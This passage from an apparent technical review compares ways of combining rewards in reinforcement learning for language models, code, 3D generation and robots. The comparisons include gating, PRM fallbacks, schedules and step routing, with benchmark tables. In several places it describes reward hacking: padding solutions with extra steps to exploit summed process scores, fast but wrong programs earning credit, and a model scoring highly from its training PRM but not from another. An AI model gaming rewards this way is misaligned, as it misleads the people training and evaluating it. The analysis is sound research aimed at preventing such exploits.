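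Gating causes a different problem with penalties, which make up three of Verma's four secondary terms. The gate cancels them when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer loses no extra points even after twenty pointless searches. A right answer still incurs them. If they total more than about 1.4 points, the right answer scores below a wrong one, so gated penalties need a cap.

Verma also trained the agent without the gate but with the rest of the later recipe, which included a method for controlling entropy. That run did not collapse, but the agent performed worse, so the gate seems to improve learning without being the only thing that prevents collapse. When Verma removed the secondary terms altogether and trained the agent on $F$ alone, it made excessive tool calls and had collapsed by about step 600.

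### Correct programs and fast programs

The most direct comparison of ways to combine rewards is in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* by Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They trained models to write programs that are both correct and fast, and rewarded a program for speed if it ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. Every reward scored the finished program, so the results concern how to combine rewards, not when to give them.

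The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 updates. The last two columns count only correct programs that also meet the speed requirement.

| Training reward | Correct (%) | In the fastest half (%) | In the fastest 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, on the same improved tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Speed counts only if the program is correct | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
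| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 |
| Speed only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rewards together lowered correctness by 11 percentage points, because fast programs that gave wrong answers still earned credit. The gated reward avoided that loss and also produced more fast programs. Giving correct programs a finer, continuous score for speed didn't help, as only 24.3% of programs were both correct and in the fastest half. Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarser scores filter out noise in the timing measurements.

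The single reward for being both correct and fast produced the most fast programs, but with a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, 55.7% of programs were correct, compared with 60.0% after training on correctness alone with the same tests. A gated reward with graded speed levels kept correctness at 59.6%, but fewer programs were in the fastest half (36.3%, compared with 39.6% under the single reward).

These gates also bring back the problem of rare success. Chambon and colleagues report that early in one run, 40% to 50% of groups could not produce an update under a pass-or-fail reward for correctness and speed, mostly because every program failed. Very strict time limits made this worse. The researchers stopped three such runs halfway, when 31% to 36% of programs were correct, compared with 41% to 43% at the same point in two other runs. In the main experiments, they sampled more programs per prompt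 and used larger batches, which reduces the problem but requires more computation per prompt.

A gate that rewards correct steps only after full success would leave nearly every group in the ten-step task at $p = 0.5$ with no update, removing the early signal that made the stepwise reward useful.

### Using step scores only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the opposite condition. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the method uses only the outcome reward. If every answer is wrong, it uses scores from a process reward model (PRM), and if every answer is right, it makes no update. The process reward can't outweigh the outcome reward within a group because the two never apply to the same group.

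When the PRM's rewards replace the sequence-level reward, each step's advantage is its reward-to-go, normalised over all the steps in the group. This happens often. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct answer for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, and one epoch of ordinary GRPO lowered that share only to 39.9%.

The next table shows this model's accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Two of the methods multiply the step scores together to get a single reward for the whole solution.

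| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 24.8 |
| Step scores alone | 21.7 |
| Outcome reward, with step scores when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8 |
| Product of step scores alone | 10.0 |
| Outcome reward, with the product when every rollout fails | 26.7 |

The gate most clearly helps by preventing damage. The product of step scores was very harmful as the only reward but slightly useful as a fallback. The gain over training on outcomes alone is less certain. More than two thirds of VeriGate's lead over GRPO comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects biases in GRPO's normalisation and uses no process reward, averaged 26.6%.

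Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a seven-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so small changes from a low score count heavily. The larger model's biggest relative gain is on AIME, where its accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem solved out of 30. Its average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

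Adding up step scores also means the fallback can be exploited by writing more steps. Suppose one failed solution has two steps that score 0.9 each, and another has six that score 0.4 each. The sums for their opening steps are 1.8 and 2.4, which normalise to advantages of +0.65 and +1.60. Training therefore favours the opening of the longer solution, even though the PRM rated each of its steps lower.

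Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all the sums in a group doesn't change the advantages, but adding a constant to each step's score does. The proof therefore doesn't rule out padding a response with extra steps. Crediting the worst remaining step, as PURE does, would remove this incentive to pad.

The paper also tested a version that added the outcome reward to the process reward on every prompt. Increasing the outcome weight didn't reliably improve accuracy. However, this version added the outcome reward at every step, so correct solutions could earn more reward by having more steps. The result is therefore weak evidence against other ways of mixing the two rewards.

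### Lowering a reward's weight as the policy learns it

A schedule keeps an easy reward early in training and reduces it later. Zhao and colleagues did this for film editing by choosing in advance the updates at which the process weight would fall. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the weight to the policy's success rate.

ChipSeek trains language models to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Its process rewards check that the model reasons before answering, that the code compiles and that software can turn it into a physical design. The main rewards check whether the circuit works and how its power use, delay and area compare with those of a reference design. For process reward $k$, the weight after update $s$ is

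$$\alpha_k^{(s)} = \beta\,\alpha_k^{(s-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\big(1 - \bar\mu_k^{(s)}\big),$$

where $\bar\mu_k^{(s)}$ is the success rate in the current batch and $\beta$ sets how slowly the weight responds. If half of the programs compile, the compilation weight moves towards 0.5. If 95% compile, it moves towards 0.05. This is the headroom weighting of SA-MRPO with an exponent of 1, applied only to the process rewards, while the weight on working circuits stays fixed.

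Chen and colleagues normalise each reward separately, then apply the weight. In a group of eight where one program doesn't compile, that program's normalised compilation advantage is −2.65. A weight of 0.05 reduces it to −0.13. Because the weight comes after normalisation, it doesn't cancel even when every circuit in the group fails its functional test.

The full ChipSeek method reduced delay, area and power more than GRPO did. Average delay was 0.84 with ChipSeek and 0.89 with GRPO (lower is better). But ChipSeek also changes the normalisation and how it weights the design goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

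Removing rewards one at a time shows how much each contributes. Removing the reward for reasoning first cut the share of working circuits from 71.4% to 61.4%. Removing the compilation reward lowered it by only 0.45 points, probably because a circuit must compile to pass its functional test anyway. An easy reward therefore seems more useful when it encourages something the main reward doesn't already require.

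Like headroom in SA-MRPO, the success rate is an imperfect guide to what the policy can still learn. But if the policy starts to forget how to write valid code, the success rate falls and the weight rises again. A schedule based only on the update number can't respond to this forgetting.

### Training on one reward at a time

Training can also alternate between rewards. In *OuroReward*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train generators that make 3D objects from text, with rewards for overall quality, agreement with the prompt, geometry and texture. Each reward scores the finished object, so the method addresses conflict between these qualities without stepwise scores.

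To choose the order of the rewards, the researchers first make four short training runs, each on a single reward. For each pair of rewards, they measure how closely the gradients align and whether the rewards rise and fall together. They then find the cycle whose neighbouring rewards are most compatible and start with the reward that is most compatible with the others. In the main experiment, they trained on overall quality, then agreement with the prompt, then geometry, then texture, before returning to overall quality for the rest of training.

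The change from one reward to the next is gradual. If $H$ is the remaining headroom of the current reward, the training reward is

$$R = H R_{\text{current}} + (1-H) R_{\text{next}} .$$

When the headroom on geometry is 0.7, geometry gets 70% of the weight and texture gets 30%. When the headroom falls to 0.2, texture gets 80%.

With the generator TRELLIS, training on the average of the four rewards raised the score from the reward model HyperScore from 3.47 to 4.05. The new method reached 4.48. A second evaluator, Rank2Score, which wasn't used to train those versions, gave 3.71 before training, 3.80 for averaging and 3.94 for the new method. People also preferred the new method's objects. But all of these comparisons include a new way of choosing prompts, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the order of the rewards.

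The rule for moving on could also trigger too early. Cui and colleagues treat a reward as stable when its headroom changes by less than 0.05 between consecutive updates. A reward that improves steadily by 0.02 per update also meets that condition, even though it would gain another 0.2 over the next ten. Once training has moved on to texture, geometry no longer earns reward, so nothing directly prevents it from getting worse.

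### When finishing one stage makes the next harder

Robots often have to undo what an earlier reward encouraged. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots, each with one arm, to pick up a box, carry it and put it down. They divided the task into seven stages, each with its own rewards.

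In the lifting stage, the robot earns up to 100 points per metre of box height. In the lowering stage, it earns up to 100 points for every metre the box drops below its maximum height. If both rewards had their full weight, lowering the box by ten centimetres would gain ten points from the lowering reward and lose ten from the lifting reward, so together they would give the robot no reason to put the box down.

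The researchers avoid this by changing the weights between episodes. They multiply the weights for the stage in which the last episode ended by a constant $K$, up to a maximum, and divide the weights for all other stages by $K$, down to a small minimum. A robot that keeps getting stuck while holding the box in the air therefore receives more reward for lowering it and less for lifting it.

An and colleagues report that, in simulations of long tasks, their method trained 55% more efficiently and finished tasks 18.6% faster than earlier methods. On real hardware, a single robot succeeded in eight of nine trials. During training, when pairs of robots first reached a new stage, more episodes ended in earlier stages again. The researchers interpret this as the policy refining its earlier movements to suit later ones, but partial forgetting would produce the same pattern. In either case, the rule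 raises the weights of the stages where episodes end, so the robots practise them again.

### Rewarding only the current step

Routing changes the reward weights within a single attempt, rather than over the course of training as a schedule does. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's task into ordered steps and activates only the current step's reward. For example, a robot might earn reward for approaching an object until it grasps the object, and then only for moving it to its target. The robot also receives a one-time bonus for completing each step.

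The main comparison is between activating a set of reward functions step by step and activating all of the same functions throughout the attempt. The researchers also varied whether the policy and its critic received the current step number. The table gives success rates in percent on tasks from three simulated benchmarks.

| Active rewards | Step number given | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | Average |
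|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | Yes | 92.20 | 62.00 | 49.12 | 67.77 |
| All steps at once | Yes | 62.85 | 21.60 | 44.00 | 42.82 |
| Current step only | No | 46.38 | 44.40 | 49.83 | 46.87 |
| All steps at once | No | 52.98 | 20.00 | 47.61 | 40.19 |

When the policy was given the step number, routing raised the average success rate by 25 points. Without it, the average gain was less than 7 points, and routing did worse on Meta-World. A likely reason is that, without the step number, the policy's input doesn't show which reward applies. With the arm in the same position, the policy might be rewarded for moving it towards an object at one step and away from the object at another.

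The version with all rewards active also lacked the bonus for completing a step, so some of the 25-point gap may come from the bonus. A run with all rewards active and the bonus included would separate the two effects.

Routing depends on knowing when a step is complete. The comparison above used exact information from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues replaced it by using a vision-language model to judge completion from camera images. Across 75 tasks, the average success rate was 58.8% with the simulator's information, 49.0% with the vision-language model, and 8.8% with a reward given only at the end. On SoftGym, which covers cloth, rope and fluids, the model-based version reached 38.3%, barely above the 37.2% for a reward given only at the end.

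Wrongly accepting incomplete steps did much more damage than wrongly rejecting completed ones. When the researchers made the check accept 30% of incomplete steps, the success rate fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When they made it reject 30% of completed steps, the rate fell to 66.0%. The robot can try the check again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance gives it the bonus and starts rewarding the next step before it is ready.

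Frequent checks make wrong acceptances more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of accepting an incomplete step, eight independent checks have about a 34% chance of including at least one wrong acceptance. This fits the results on Meta-World, where the success rate was 12.7% with a check every 16 moves and 31.4% with a check every 128.

The active reward can still encourage delay because it covers maintaining conditions such as a firm grasp, as well as making progress. If the reward for maintaining those conditions is positive at every moment, a robot could get more reward by holding an object than by collecting the bonus for the next step. The total reward for waiting has to stay below the reward for finishing.

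### Training separate policies

Another way to prevent rewards from competing during training is to train a separate policy for each one and combine the policies afterwards. Chambon and colleagues discuss an argument, based on work by Zheng and colleagues, that averaging the parameters of a policy trained for correctness and one trained for speed can approximate training on both rewards. A designer can then adjust the trade-off by changing the weights in the average, without retraining.

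This approach requires each reward to teach something useful by itself. It fails in the code experiment, where the policy trained only for speed produced no correct programs. If a system answered half of its requests with that policy and half with the one trained only for correctness, its share of correct programs would be half of 46.9%, or about 23%, and its share of correct programs in the fastest half would be about 10%. Choosing between policies at random can only give an average of their results. Averaging their parameters could do better, but a policy that has learned to write fast, wrong programs is a poor starting point.

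Robots that use a separate policy for each stage have a different problem. An and colleagues explain that performance drops when the robot switches policies, because each policy covers only its own part of the task. For example, a grasping policy might hold a box in a way that makes it hard to carry. An and colleagues therefore trained a single policy for all seven stages.

### What to monitor during training

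Any of these methods can fail while the total reward rises, so each reward needs its own curve. For a gated reward, the plot should show the secondary score both before and after the gate. Otherwise, a fall in the secondary reward could mean either worse behaviour or fewer correct answers. With schedules and routing, it also helps to record the weights and the share of attempts that reach each step.

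The second measurement is how much each reward varies within groups. If the sequence-level reward doesn't vary in most groups, the remedy is easier prompts, more rollouts or some form of partial credit rather than a larger weight. Counting groups where every rollout fails separately from groups where every rollout succeeds is useful because only the failures call for a remedy.

The covariance between the sequence-level reward and the final advantage shows whether updates favour success. Suppose a group contains six wrong, well-formatted answers and two right, badly formatted ones, scored as in the gate example. If the rewards are simply added, the covariance between correctness and the total reward is −0.09, so training discourages correct answers. With either gate, the covariance is +0.19. The calculation should use the advantages after gating, weighting and normalisation, because any of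 these can change the sign.

Even with these measurements, the finished sequence should be tested on problems outside the training set, using a different judge from the one that supplies the reward, or an exact check where one exists. Agrawal and colleagues found that, on hard problems, a model trained on the product of one PRM's scores received an average score of 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from another, and only 1.7% of its answers were correct.

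The test also has to be large enough to detect a decline. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. With so few questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on the small test's trivia questions but 55.6% on a set of 500, where the margin is about 4 points.
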